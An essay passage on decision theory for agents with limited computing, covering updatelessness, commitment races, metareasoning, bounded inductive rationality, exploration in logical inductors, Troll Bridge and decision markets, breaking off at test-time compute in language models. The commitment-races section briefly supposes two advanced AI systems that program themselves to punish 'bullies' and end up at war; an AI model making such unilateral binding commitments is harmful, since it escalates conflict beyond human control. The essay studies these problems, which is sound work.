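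*Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2023) proposes a compromise in which an agent changes some of its early probabilities without fully updating on what it learns. One of the idea's originators explains in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the agent was originally meant to revise these probabilities when it became aware of a new possibility or thought of a better principle for setting them. An agent might correct its probability for "2+2=5" on these grounds, but it would still have to decide which corrections come from better principles and which come only from learning about the digit.

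### Commitment races

In bargaining, learning what the other side will do can weaken an agent's position. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and each names a share. If the shares total no more than $100, each agent gets the share it named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

If the second agent knows that the first will read its program before naming a share, it can commit to demanding $99. The first agent discovers this and can do no better than ask for $1. If the first agent had instead committed to demanding $50 without reading the program, and the second had known this, the second could have done no better than ask for $50, and the first would have received $49 more.

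Daniel Kokotajlo describes the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. The order that matters depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time.

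Both agents can also commit without knowing about each other. If each binds itself to demanding $60, neither gets anything. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that program themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula for fair division that can produce a different answer. When the systems meet years later, they end up at war.

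Kokotajlo argues that even a sensible agent that sees this coming will weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing first, and that the second will push it to commit sooner than would otherwise be best. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to anything at the time.

An updateless agent can commit early without settling every detail, because its policy can be to decide later. But it has to judge from its early beliefs whether waiting is safe. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski calls the contest between two such agents "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing one act, and has less time to do it. He concludes that updatelessness still seems right for observations but doesn't seem to make sense for logical facts,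 though he is uncomfortable about treating the two so differently.

### Replies from 2024 to 2026

Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that no general rule determines which information an agent should let its actions depend on. Responding to what it learns about others lets an agent adapt to them, but can also let them exploit it. Agents with different early beliefs will weigh this benefit and risk differently, and their policies may conflict.

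Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that a rational agent should almost never need to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything if it responds as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said this leaves open which responses the past self should want. In the division of $100, the first agent can safely read the other's program if it will demand $50 regardless of what it reads. But it still has to choose the $50 before reading, and the other agent may have settled on $60.

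Another commenter on Soto's post proposed an agent that is updateless about observations but updates freely on computations. This agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses money in muggings with a logical coin, but the commenter expected these muggings to be rare. Soto agreed that muggings in this exact form would be rare, but thought that bargaining could produce equivalent situations, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing early.

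*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first claimed that a superintelligent AI could avoid commitment races by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The paper now claims that its solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster, as when two agents demand $51 each. The solution doesn't stop them from racing to commit.

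In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would keep their decision-making methods over time. These conditions bear on whether an agent would want to replace itself, as in the successor argument. They don't by themselves settle how two agents with different early beliefs should divide $100.

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without them. In principle, they could reduce the harm from incompatible commitments even if the parties never agreed on what was fair.

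### Decisions that these cases leave untouched

None of this applies when nobody else's behaviour depends on what the agent knows or would do if it knew more. For example, if the bookmaker offers the 15-cent bet on a digit of π to everyone at the same price and lets the agent take its time, knowing the digit is still worth 8.5 cents.

A small change to the terms can reverse this. If the bet costs 5 cents and the chance of a 7 is 10%, an agent that accepts at once expects to gain 5 cents. If the bookmaker withdraws the offer as soon as he sees the agent start computing, an agent that thinks first loses that expected gain. The bookmaker only has to watch the agent, so he doesn't need a reliable way to predict it.

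A mathematician deciding whether to spend another year checking a proof can usually ignore the problem, since the proof is right or wrong whether she checks it. Even among agents that deal with each other, Kokotajlo expects reputation to prevent most races when the stakes are low, because giving in to one threat invites more. Soto takes the problem seriously but still thinks it likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe.

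## The case for a theory that includes the cost of thinking

Even when nobody reacts to an agent's thinking, the agent has to decide which calculations to do and when to stop. Logical induction doesn't help with either choice, but two other research programmes treat thinking as part of the decision. In rational metareasoning, the agent estimates a computation's value before running it. In bounded inductive rationality, the agent learns from its rewards which ways of deciding work well.

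### What one computation is worth

Rational metareasoning developed largely from work on game-playing programs, which have too little time to examine every line of play. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces its central idea to J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good. In 1968, each proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve the decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a general theory between 1988 and 1991.

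The value of a computation is the expected gain in the quality of the choice, less the computation's cost. Suppose an agent's expected utilities for two acts are 0.60 and 0.55, and a computation will change the second figure to 0.75 or 0.35, with equal chances. If it rises, the agent will take the second act, and if it falls, the agent will take the first. The expected utility of choosing after the computation is therefore

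0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.675

The agent can get 0.60 by choosing now, so the computation is worth 0.075 before its cost. The agent should run it if it costs 0.05, but should take the first act at once if it costs 0.10.

After one computation, the agent may want to run another. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's full definition of the value of a computation, which accounts for this. The value is the expected improvement from running the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations the agent runs.

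Hay and colleagues treat the whole process as a series of choices. At each point, the agent can pay c for another computation or stop and take the act that looks best. The value of a policy for making these choices is

E[maxᵢ μᵢ − cN]

where N is the number of computations the agent ends up running and μᵢ is its expected utility for act i when it stops. The best policy is the one that makes this value as large as possible.

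### Two computations that are worthless alone

Valuing each computation as if it were the last is much easier. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy, and it can stop too early. Suppose the two acts have estimated values of 0.60 and 0.40, and two independent computations can each raise or lower the second estimate by 0.15 with equal probability. One computation can raise it only to 0.55, which doesn't change the choice, so neither computation has any value by itself. The table shows what happens if the agent runs both.

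| Results | Chance | Second act | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 1/4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One up, one down | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both down | 1/4 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.625, so the two computations together are worth 0.025. A myopic agent runs neither, however little compute they take.

An agent that plans ahead doesn't always have to run both computations. If the first lowers the figure to 0.25, the second can't raise it above 0.40, so the agent stops. It therefore runs 1.5 computations on average, and the plan is worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.0167. Committing to both from the start would be worthwhile only if each cost less than 0.0125.

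Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy runs a computation, the best policy does too, so the myopic policy can err only by stopping too early. They also prove that stopping is best if the myopic policy would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to. The example fails this test when the penalty for computing is small. After a good first result, the second act is valued at 0.55 and the second computation is worth 0.05, so the myopic policy would continue.

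The value of a computation also depends on acts it gives no information about. In an example from Hay and colleagues, the first act is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The third has a known value. The agent can give up 0.2 in value to learn exactly what either uncertain act is worth. If the third act is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first act, because it would choose the second even after learning that the second was worth only 0.25. If the third act is worth 1, the agent should start with the second act, because learning that it was worth only 0.25 would make the agent switch to the third.

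The theory also gives an upper limit on the average number of computations the best policy performs. The limit is the value of knowing everything relevant, divided by c, the cost of each computation. In the 15-cent bet on a digit of π, knowing the digit is worth 8.5 cents. If each computation costs a tenth of a cent, the best policy performs at most 85 on average.

In a single case it may take many more. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an act that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. Simulating the second act gives evidence about its success rate, but successes and failures can keep cancelling out. If simulations are cheap enough, another is worth running whenever the two counts are equal or differ by one. The agent can therefore spend more on simulations than the decision was worth, because money already spent doesn't affect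 whether the next simulation is worthwhile.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations need probabilities for the results of computations that the agent hasn't run. Hay and colleagues take them from a statistical model. In one case, the agent chooses between an act with a known success rate λ and an act whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The best policy then never runs more than

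λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations of the uncertain act. If λ is 0.5 and each simulation costs 0.001, the limit is 247. Logical induction offers no comparable limit for a single decision. But this one depends on the model, and an agent that has to decide whether to look for a proof may have no good model of what it will find.

Icard describes a common substitute in which programmers sort computations into types by easily detected features, and the program learns from experience how much each type tends to change its estimates. These learned figures often violate the reflection principle. Suppose the agent in the first example wrongly expects the computation to move its estimate for the second act from 0.55 to either 0.80 or 0.40. These average 0.60, so the agent expects its estimate to rise. It therefore values the computation at 0.10, when the computation is worth 0.075.

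Such errors may be tolerable. Icard reports that Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello used learned estimates and searched thirteen times as efficiently as the standard method. He suggests that an agent with limited resources may do better with a simple, incoherent model of its own thinking than with an accurate but complicated one.

A more basic difficulty, raised in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, is that estimates made in limited time can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. But many theories of limited reasoners still use ordinary probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations. A logical inductor's prices could in principle replace the statistical model, but LIA is far too slow for this.

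### Deciding whether to decide

Finding that a computation is worth 0.075 also takes a calculation. If this calculation costs 0.08, the agent would have done better to skip it and take the first act. The agent could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that estimate has a cost too. This is the regress that Savage feared, and Icard notes that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described it in 1949.

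Planning how to think also takes resources. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that an agent can't use those same resources to solve the problem, so it has to decide how to divide what it has between planning and solving.

Icard argues that decision theory can't guide every choice an agent makes. Consulting the theory is a form of deliberation, and under the theory, it is sometimes best to act without deliberating. A driver who reaches a fork at top speed should pick a road immediately, but if she consults the theory to learn this, she is already deliberating. Someone else can still use the theory to judge whether she acted well.

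He proposes to stop the regress with a quick automatic check that has only two possible results, thinking or acting. The agent runs it at the start and again after each period of thought, without deliberating about whether to run it. The check might use only a rough estimate of the problem's importance. If the result is thinking, the agent can think about anything, including how best to think.

Simple rules of this kind can work well. Icard cites a program that looks only at the length of a list to pick one of three sorting methods, and it sorts faster than any of the three alone. But he leaves the testing of his own proposal to later work, and nothing in the proposal guarantees that the automatic check is good.

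### Judging programs instead of computations

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by evaluating an agent's whole program. They consider it seldom useful to look for the best sequence of computations for each decision, because this is often harder than the decision itself. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine does better, on average, in the situations the agent will face. In symbols,

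l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M

where M is the machine, E is the set of possible environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running the program. Any time the program spends planning its own thinking is part of its running time, so V already includes the cost. The agent doesn't have to prove that its way of thinking is the best one. It only has to run the program.

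Their main example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has a fast method that takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, a medium one that takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and a slow one that takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. When time runs out, the machine uses the best answer it has.

| Program | Next letter after exactly 8 seconds | Next letter at a random time within 10 seconds |
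|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The slow method is best when the deadline is known but too risky when it isn't. In the last column, running the fast method first does no harm on average, and it would help if early deadlines were more likely. In the paper's simulations, the best sequence of methods outperformed the best single method by about 7% at around six letters a minute.

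An agent that doesn't know how long it has can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. If it has to act after 30 seconds, the last program it completed is the 8-second one, which used just over a quarter of the available time. Russell and Subramanian prove that, under suitable conditions, a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. The agent still needs a signal to stop, such as the arrival of the next letter or a target for the quality of its answer.

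Bounded optimality moves the hard problem to the designer, who must find the best program for the machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian could not say which. The designer also has to decide how long to search. This is less troubling than the original regress, because she can search once and use the result for many decisions.

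### Learning which promises to believe

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* requires less of the designer because the agent learns while it makes decisions. In each round t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward of its choice as aₜ, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a specific reward for taking it.

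The criterion has two parts. First, the agent must not keep overestimating its rewards. The average

(1/T) · [(a₁ − r₁) + … + (a_T − r_T)]

may be positive for a while, but in the long run it must not stay above any positive number. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent gets this evidence by testing the hypothesis, which means taking the option it recommends. The total of reward minus promise over these tests must fall without limit, counted at the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

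Both parts are necessary. An agent that always expected zero reward would never overestimate, but it could make terrible choices. The second part prevents this, because testing a hypothesis that correctly predicts higher rewards than the agent expects never produces the evidence the agent would need to keep rejecting it.

The paper's definition of an option is broad enough to include thinking longer, though the paper doesn't discuss it. In the 15-cent bet, where a delay costs 5 cents and reveals the digit, all the rewards lie between 0 and 1 if we add 15 cents to every result and measure in dollars.

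| Option | Reward if the digit is a 7 | Reward otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Decline at once | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pay, wait, then choose | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.185 |

A hypothesis that recommends declining and promises 0.15 is always right, so the agent can estimate less than 0.15 in only a finite number of rounds. A hypothesis that recommends waiting and promises 0.18 earns an average of 0.005 more than it promises on each test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The agent's estimates must eventually stay at or above 0.18, and since it cannot keep overestimating, its average reward must also reach at least 0.18. The same argument works for any promise below 0.185, so in the long run the agent has to accept the penalty for waiting in almost every round.

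This follows from one of the paper's main theorems. If an option's rewards have a known average and otherwise look random to any program with as much computing time as the agent, the agent's average reward comes to match or exceed that average. A simpler theorem gives the same result for an option that guarantees a minimum reward. Both theorems require that a fast program can pick out the option and calculate its average or guaranteed minimum.

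This only partly captures the choice to think. Someone has to put "pay and wait" on the list of options, and its reward counts only in the current round. The agent gets no credit for a calculation that doesn't help with today's bet but proves a theorem that would help with the next hundred. The theory also treats two kinds of thinking differently. A delay that the agent chooses as an option reduces its reward, but the computing that a hypothesis does before making a recommendation, up to its time limit, does not.

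### An auction between hypotheses

The paper proves that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance each round. It bids the reward it promises or the money in its account, whichever is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

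The paper's example gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Because the accounts never go below zero, the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance, which is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds. This guarantees, for a definite number of rounds, that the agent has overestimated its reward by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

There is no such guarantee about how soon a good hypothesis is first tested. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends declining the 15-cent bet, and hypothesis 10 recommends paying for the delay. If hypothesis 1 wins the first round, when all the bids are zero, it can bid 0.15 in every later round. Hypothesis 10 receives a hundredth of hypothesis 1's allowance and needs about 1.8 million rounds to save more than 0.15.

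Larger allowances speed this up. With allowances of 1/(√n·i²), hypothesis 10 can outbid hypothesis 1 after about 70 rounds, but the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises to about 0.10. Both sets of allowances meet the criterion, so the criterion doesn't determine how quickly an agent should try thinking longer.

The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses. If each hypothesis can use up to g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) steps multiplied by a factor that can grow almost as slowly as the designer likes. But the agent can't be as fast as its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent was not going to take, and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test that hypothesis.

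The criterion uses only the rewards the agent actually receives, so applying it doesn't require knowing what reward another option would have given. This matters when rewards depend on the agent's own program. In one of the paper's examples, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second would give 1 if the agent's program chose the first. The agent gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first almost every time. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own choice faces a contradiction, because whichever option it expects to choose, the other is worth more.

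When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, they can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. They may learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual betrayal. In the division of $100, an agent that can demand anything from $1 to $99 can guarantee itself only $1, so the criterion allows nearly any split. It therefore doesn't determine which agent should commit first or how much either should demand.

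### How the theories compare with logical induction

The three theories start from different assumptions and guarantee different things.

| Theory | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational metareasoning | Probabilities for the results of computations, and their cost | Conditions for stopping, and limits on expected computing | Approximations for particular tasks |
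| Bounded inductive rationality | A long series of decisions, with a reward after each | Good average rewards in the long run | An auction over a growing list of hypotheses |
| Logical induction | A computable source of proved sentences | Prices that no fast trader can exploit | LIA, but far too slowly for practical use |

Metareasoning has the best practical record, though only in simplified forms. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* notes that earlier work on metareasoning for planning used simplifications and approximations to avoid the complexity of the general problem. For example, Hay and colleagues modified a Go program to choose which first moves to simulate by how useful the results might be, and to stop when further simulation didn't seem worth its cost. On a small board, with 10,000 simulated games per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard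 search method. The researchers set the cost of a simulation by trying different values and using one that worked well, rather than deriving it from a theory.

Bounded inductive rationality is closer to logical induction. Its hypotheses resemble traders with limited budgets, and its main guarantees also hold only in the long run. But it does not establish the relationships between prices that logical induction does. The paper leaves open whether a stronger criterion could make an agent's estimates coherent, and whether the theory could help people build better real systems.

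The most ambitious version of Savage's request is for a theory that could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any problem. According to the paper, no such theory can exist. An agent that meets the paper's criterion can learn how long to think about bets on π, but it may make any choice on the first bet.

Metareasoning can at least give an answer for a decision that comes up only once, such as whether to pay for the delay before a single 15-cent bet. But it takes the probability of a 7 as given, and logical induction doesn't guarantee a good estimate of it on any particular day.

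## Whether an agent can put a price on its own choice to think

Before an agent decides whether a delay is worthwhile, it needs to estimate how well it will do if it waits. In the earlier argument for waiting, the agent had a formula for this. An agent without a formula has to estimate its utility on the supposition that it waits, so the estimate is partly about its own behaviour. If it wrongly expects waiting to go badly, it won't wait, and it may never discover the mistake.

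### Conditional prices

Logical induction has no decision rule, but there is an obvious one to add. The agent supposes each act in turn and picks the one with the highest expected utility:

Aₙ = the act a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a)

Aₙ is the agent's choice on day n, and Uₙ is the utility it ends up with. The agent is a program, so "the agent waits on day n" is a sentence about a program's output, and a logical inductor can price it like any other sentence.

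Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. They cap it at $1 because the inductor may not yet have learned how "and" works. If it prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent on day 17, the uncapped price would be $12. To get a conditional expectation, they take the usual average of prices but use conditional prices.

The theorem on closure under conditioning states that the prices given a sentence ψ form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. The proof turns a bet at a conditional price into ordinary trades. Suppose "the agent waits" costs 50 cents and "the agent waits and the digit is a 7" costs 5 cents, so the price of a 7 given waiting is 10 cents. A trader buys one share of the second sentence and sells a tenth of a share of the first, for a net cost of zero. If the agent waits, the trader gains 90 cents on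 a 7 and loses 10 cents on any other digit. If the agent doesn't wait, shares of both sentences are worthless and the bet is void.

The theorem therefore gives no protection when the axioms refute ψ. Once the deductive process has released the refutation, no truth assignment is plausible under the enlarged set of axioms, so no trader can have unlimited plausible profits, and any conditional prices would pass the test.

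### An agent that never waits

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how this can trap an agent in the five-and-ten problem. An agent following the rule above can take $5, for a utility of 0.5, or $10, for a utility of 1. It should learn to take the $10, but with one logical inductor that Garrabrant describes, it settles on the $5.

An agent can fall into the same trap when deciding whether to think. In the 15-cent bet with a 5-cent delay, an agent that starts with 15 cents still has 15 cents if it declines. If it waits, it ends up with 18.5 cents on average, but only 10 cents when the digit isn't a 7.

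1. A trader with most of the market's money bets that if the agent waits, the digit won't be a 7. This pushes the agent's estimate for waiting down to 10 cents.
2. The agent's estimate for declining is 15 cents, which is correct, so it declines.
3. The deductive process releases the calculation of the agent's choice, which refutes "the agent waits". The trader's bet is void and it loses nothing.
4. The trader makes the same bet on the next digit.

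The agent misses out on an average of 3.5 cents per bet, forever. A rich trader that bet on every digit of π being a 7 would eventually lose its money, but this trader never does, because its bets are void. Other traders can't profit by correcting it, because their bets would be void too.

The price of "the agent waits" approaches 0, since the axioms refute the sentence for every bet. A small pricing error can then change the conditional estimate a lot, even without a rich trader. If "the agent waits" costs a tenth of a cent, "the agent waits and the digit is a 7" should cost a hundredth of a cent. Pricing the second sentence at 0 instead is an error of only a hundredth of a cent, but it lowers the estimate for waiting from 18.5 cents to 10.

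After Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do*, a listener compared the problem to that of a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The robot won't cross an empty street, because it has never crossed one and so has never learned that it wouldn't be hit.

### The same difficulty in decision markets

Organisations that use betting to make decisions can run into this problem too. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a separate prediction market for each act, together with a rule for choosing an act from the prices. The simplest rule picks the act with the highest predicted chance of success. The organiser then cancels all trades on the other acts, so nobody loses money by mispricing those acts.

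Even well-informed traders may set misleading prices. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) describes a market that will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and cancel all bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader should pay more for coin B, although it is less likely to land heads. If other traders discover that coin B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get his money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, the market will flip it and he will win.

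The price of coin B therefore estimates how well it does when the market chooses it, not how well it would do if someone simply flipped it. A commenter replied that this reasoning fails for a trader whose own bid might cause the flip, so the problem distorts the prices of unlikely acts more than the choice of the best act. If so, an agent would still have bad estimates of the acts it rarely takes.

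The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by decision markets under the name futarchy, answered in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions would solve the problem. This requires the organiser to make some decisions at random, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that she must then sometimes take an act that the market expects to be worse. She can make this as rare as she likes, but doing so makes the rewards to forecasters vary widely and increases her largest possible loss. If she takes an act only one time in a hundred, she has to pay a hundred times as much for a good forecast about it to give forecasters the same incentive.

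### Making the agent wait now and then

The corresponding repair for a logical inductor is forced exploration. Garrabrant adds a rule that makes the agent take any act whose price falls below a small threshold ε, such as 1 cent. If the price of "the agent waits" falls below 1 cent, the agent waits, which makes the sentence true. As with other sentences about their own prices, the price settles near the threshold. An agent that would otherwise never wait now waits about once in a hundred bets, at times the market can't predict.

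The trader that bet against waiting now loses money, because about a tenth of the digits are 7s when the agent does wait. The estimate for waiting rises towards 18.5 cents, and the agent starts to wait regularly. The criterion in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* similarly requires the agent to test hypotheses.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether it would be enough to keep the price of each act above ε without making the agent take it. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on the theory, replied that it wouldn't, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the act, not if the market merely assigns it some probability.

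Exploration costs little in the 15-cent bet. Suppose the agent usually waits, but out of 1,000 bets it accepts about 10 at once and declines another 10 at once. Compared with waiting, it loses an average of 8.5 cents on each bet it accepts at once and 3.5 cents on each it declines at once. The total loss is $1.20, out of a profit of about $35.

The agent can't simply explore less and less as it learns. Suppose the threshold on day n is 1/n dollars. On days 10, 10¹⁰ and so on, a trader can keep the price of "the agent waits" just above the threshold by buying a share each time. The shares cost little more than 10 cents in total, and the agent never explores on those days. Garrabrant explains in the comments on *What Would I Do* that the same trick works against any threshold that shrinks to zero at a quickly computable rate. The agent has to explore infinitely often within every set of days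 that a fast program can pick out.

*Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, shows how to do this while the overall rate of exploration falls to zero. The designer gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. If a set has weight 0.1, the agent explores on average at least about 0.75 times in the set's first thousand days and 1.4 times in its first million. This average grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

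The results must also arrive in time, which matters when the act is a long calculation. *A Difficulty with Density-Zero Exploration* raised the worry that a trader enforcing exploration could run up unlimited possible debts while it waited for results. This objection was later withdrawn for cases where some subsequence of the decisions gives results quickly enough.

### When exploration is dangerous or misleading

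*Musings on Exploration* lists acts an agent should never try just to see what happens, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own program with random bits. For an agent that normally checks its work, acting without checking could be just as bad. One commenter suggested that the agent could learn mostly from similar but simpler agents, whose whole histories it can simulate. The author replied that an agent following the standard rule would still explore infinitely often.

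The post favors an agent that explores only when it expects the information to be worth the temporary loss and doesn't expect irreversible harm. This is sensible for an agent with good initial beliefs. But an agent that wrongly expects waiting to be useless will expect to learn nothing useful by trying it. The post acknowledges that AIXI, which explores in this way, can get stuck with a bad belief forever.

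Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action may have different results when the agent expects to take it than when it doesn't. Garrabrant changes the five-and-ten problem so that the agent also receives $100 times its own price for "the agent takes the $5". An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105. But at any given price, exploring shows that the $10 pays $5 more, so the agent learns to take the $10. With a threshold of 1 cent, it ends up with about $11.

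An agent can learn in the same way to think too much. Suppose the bookmaker with the 5-cent bet makes his offer only while he expects the agent to answer without computing. When the agent first explores computing before it answers, he doesn't expect it, so the offer is still open. Computing costs the agent nothing and raises its average gain from 5 cents to 9.5 cents. The agent learns to compute first, and the bookmaker stops making the offer. If the agent later explores answering at once, there is still no offer, so it never discovers that a habit of answering at once would have kept the offer open.

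### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Eisenstat, an agent does badly by reasoning logically about its own exploration. The agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or wade through a stream for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses with inconsistent axioms, or if it crosses only because of its exploration rule and not because crossing looks best.

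The argument against crossing uses Löb's theorem, which says that if the axioms prove that a proof of X would make X true, then they prove X. Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose the agent has a proof of X. It believes what it has proved and knows that the stream gives 0, so it would cross only if it was exploring or its axioms were inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so X is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so its axioms prove that a proof of X would make X true. By Löb's theorem, they prove X, and the agent stays off the bridge.

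The agent is certain that there would be an explosion if it crossed, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. Demski claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then stop on the day it found this proof. He omits the proof of that claim.

The same argument applies to thinking if someone acts as the troll does. Suppose a rival destroys the result of a calculation whenever the agent's reason for waiting is one of the two the troll counts as bad. Waiting then leaves the agent with 10 cents instead of an average of 18.5, while not waiting always leaves it with 15. A proof that waiting leaves the agent with 10 cents would again make its own conclusion true, so the agent would conclude that thinking was useless and never wait except when exploring.

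*Musings on Exploration* calls Troll Bridge an unfair test because it punishes exploration itself. Most methods of learning by trial and error would fail some version of it, and so might a person if the troll reacted to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual". It seems reasonable not to expect an agent to succeed if it isn't allowed to experiment. Demski doesn't claim that such situations are common. He uses the example to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently. He compares this to chess, where a player considering a move should work out where it leads without first assuming that she must be insane to make it.

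Another reply is to weaken the link between proof and belief. One participant credits Eisenstat, in a comment, with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over if "the axioms prove X" becomes "the price of X is at least 95 cents". In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski accepts that a looser link could get an agent across the bridge, but he looks for a solution that keeps proved sentences at $1. He notes that an agent can also cross if it replaces conditional prices with counterfactuals, a separate account of what each act would lead to.

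### What a theorem would have to show

The earlier argument for waiting relied on a counterfactual of this kind. Its formula for the utility of waiting uses the digit and the inductor's later prices, but not whether the agent waits. The deductive process can therefore settle the formula's value even if the agent doesn't wait. A trader that underprices waiting then loses money, so the agent's estimate improves without any exploration. The argument is compatible with the claim that logical induction leaves the choice undecided, because it assumes a formula that the theory doesn't supply.

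For a bet on π, it is easy to supply a program that calculates what each act pays. Eisenstat notes that the original five-and-ten problem also disappears if the inductor's prices obey the rules for "not", "and" and "or" and it prices proved sentences at $1, because the agent can then prove what each act pays. He thinks the hard cases are those where the agent can't prove this and has to generalise from experience. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a year checking a proof is in this position, since she has no program that calculates what the year would produce.

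A similar question about decision markets was still unsettled in 2025. Dynomight asked Hanson which assumptions would make conditional prices match the effects of acts. Hanson replied that the trades and the decision should use the same kind of conditional, but did not say which kind. In January 2026, *Carroll Mechanisms* still described using such markets for real decisions as generally "a hard problem". It cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by getting a worse act chosen.

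A positive answer for logical induction would require a rule for estimating the utility of an act the agent doesn't take, and a proof that, for a clearly defined class of decisions, an agent using the rule comes to do as well on average as the best simple policy, such as "always wait" or "never wait". The average utility lost to exploration would have to shrink to zero, and the agent could never be forced into an irreversible act. Garrabrant's example shows that conditional prices alone can't meet these requirements for every logical inductor. A positive result would therefore need exploration, a narrower class of inductors or a different kind of counterfactual. A proof that no computable rule can meet the requirements would also settle the question.

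## What language models show about longer reasoning

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can measure how much extra thinking helps in practice by giving the same model the same questions with different amounts of computing and comparing the answers.

### Three ways to spend more computing on an answer

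Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The most common way to increase it is to have the model reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 were early models that worked this way, and many newer models have a setting for how much they reason. A user can also collect several answers to the same question and take the most common one, or the first that passes a check. Another method is search, in which a program extends the most promising partial solutions and drops the rest.

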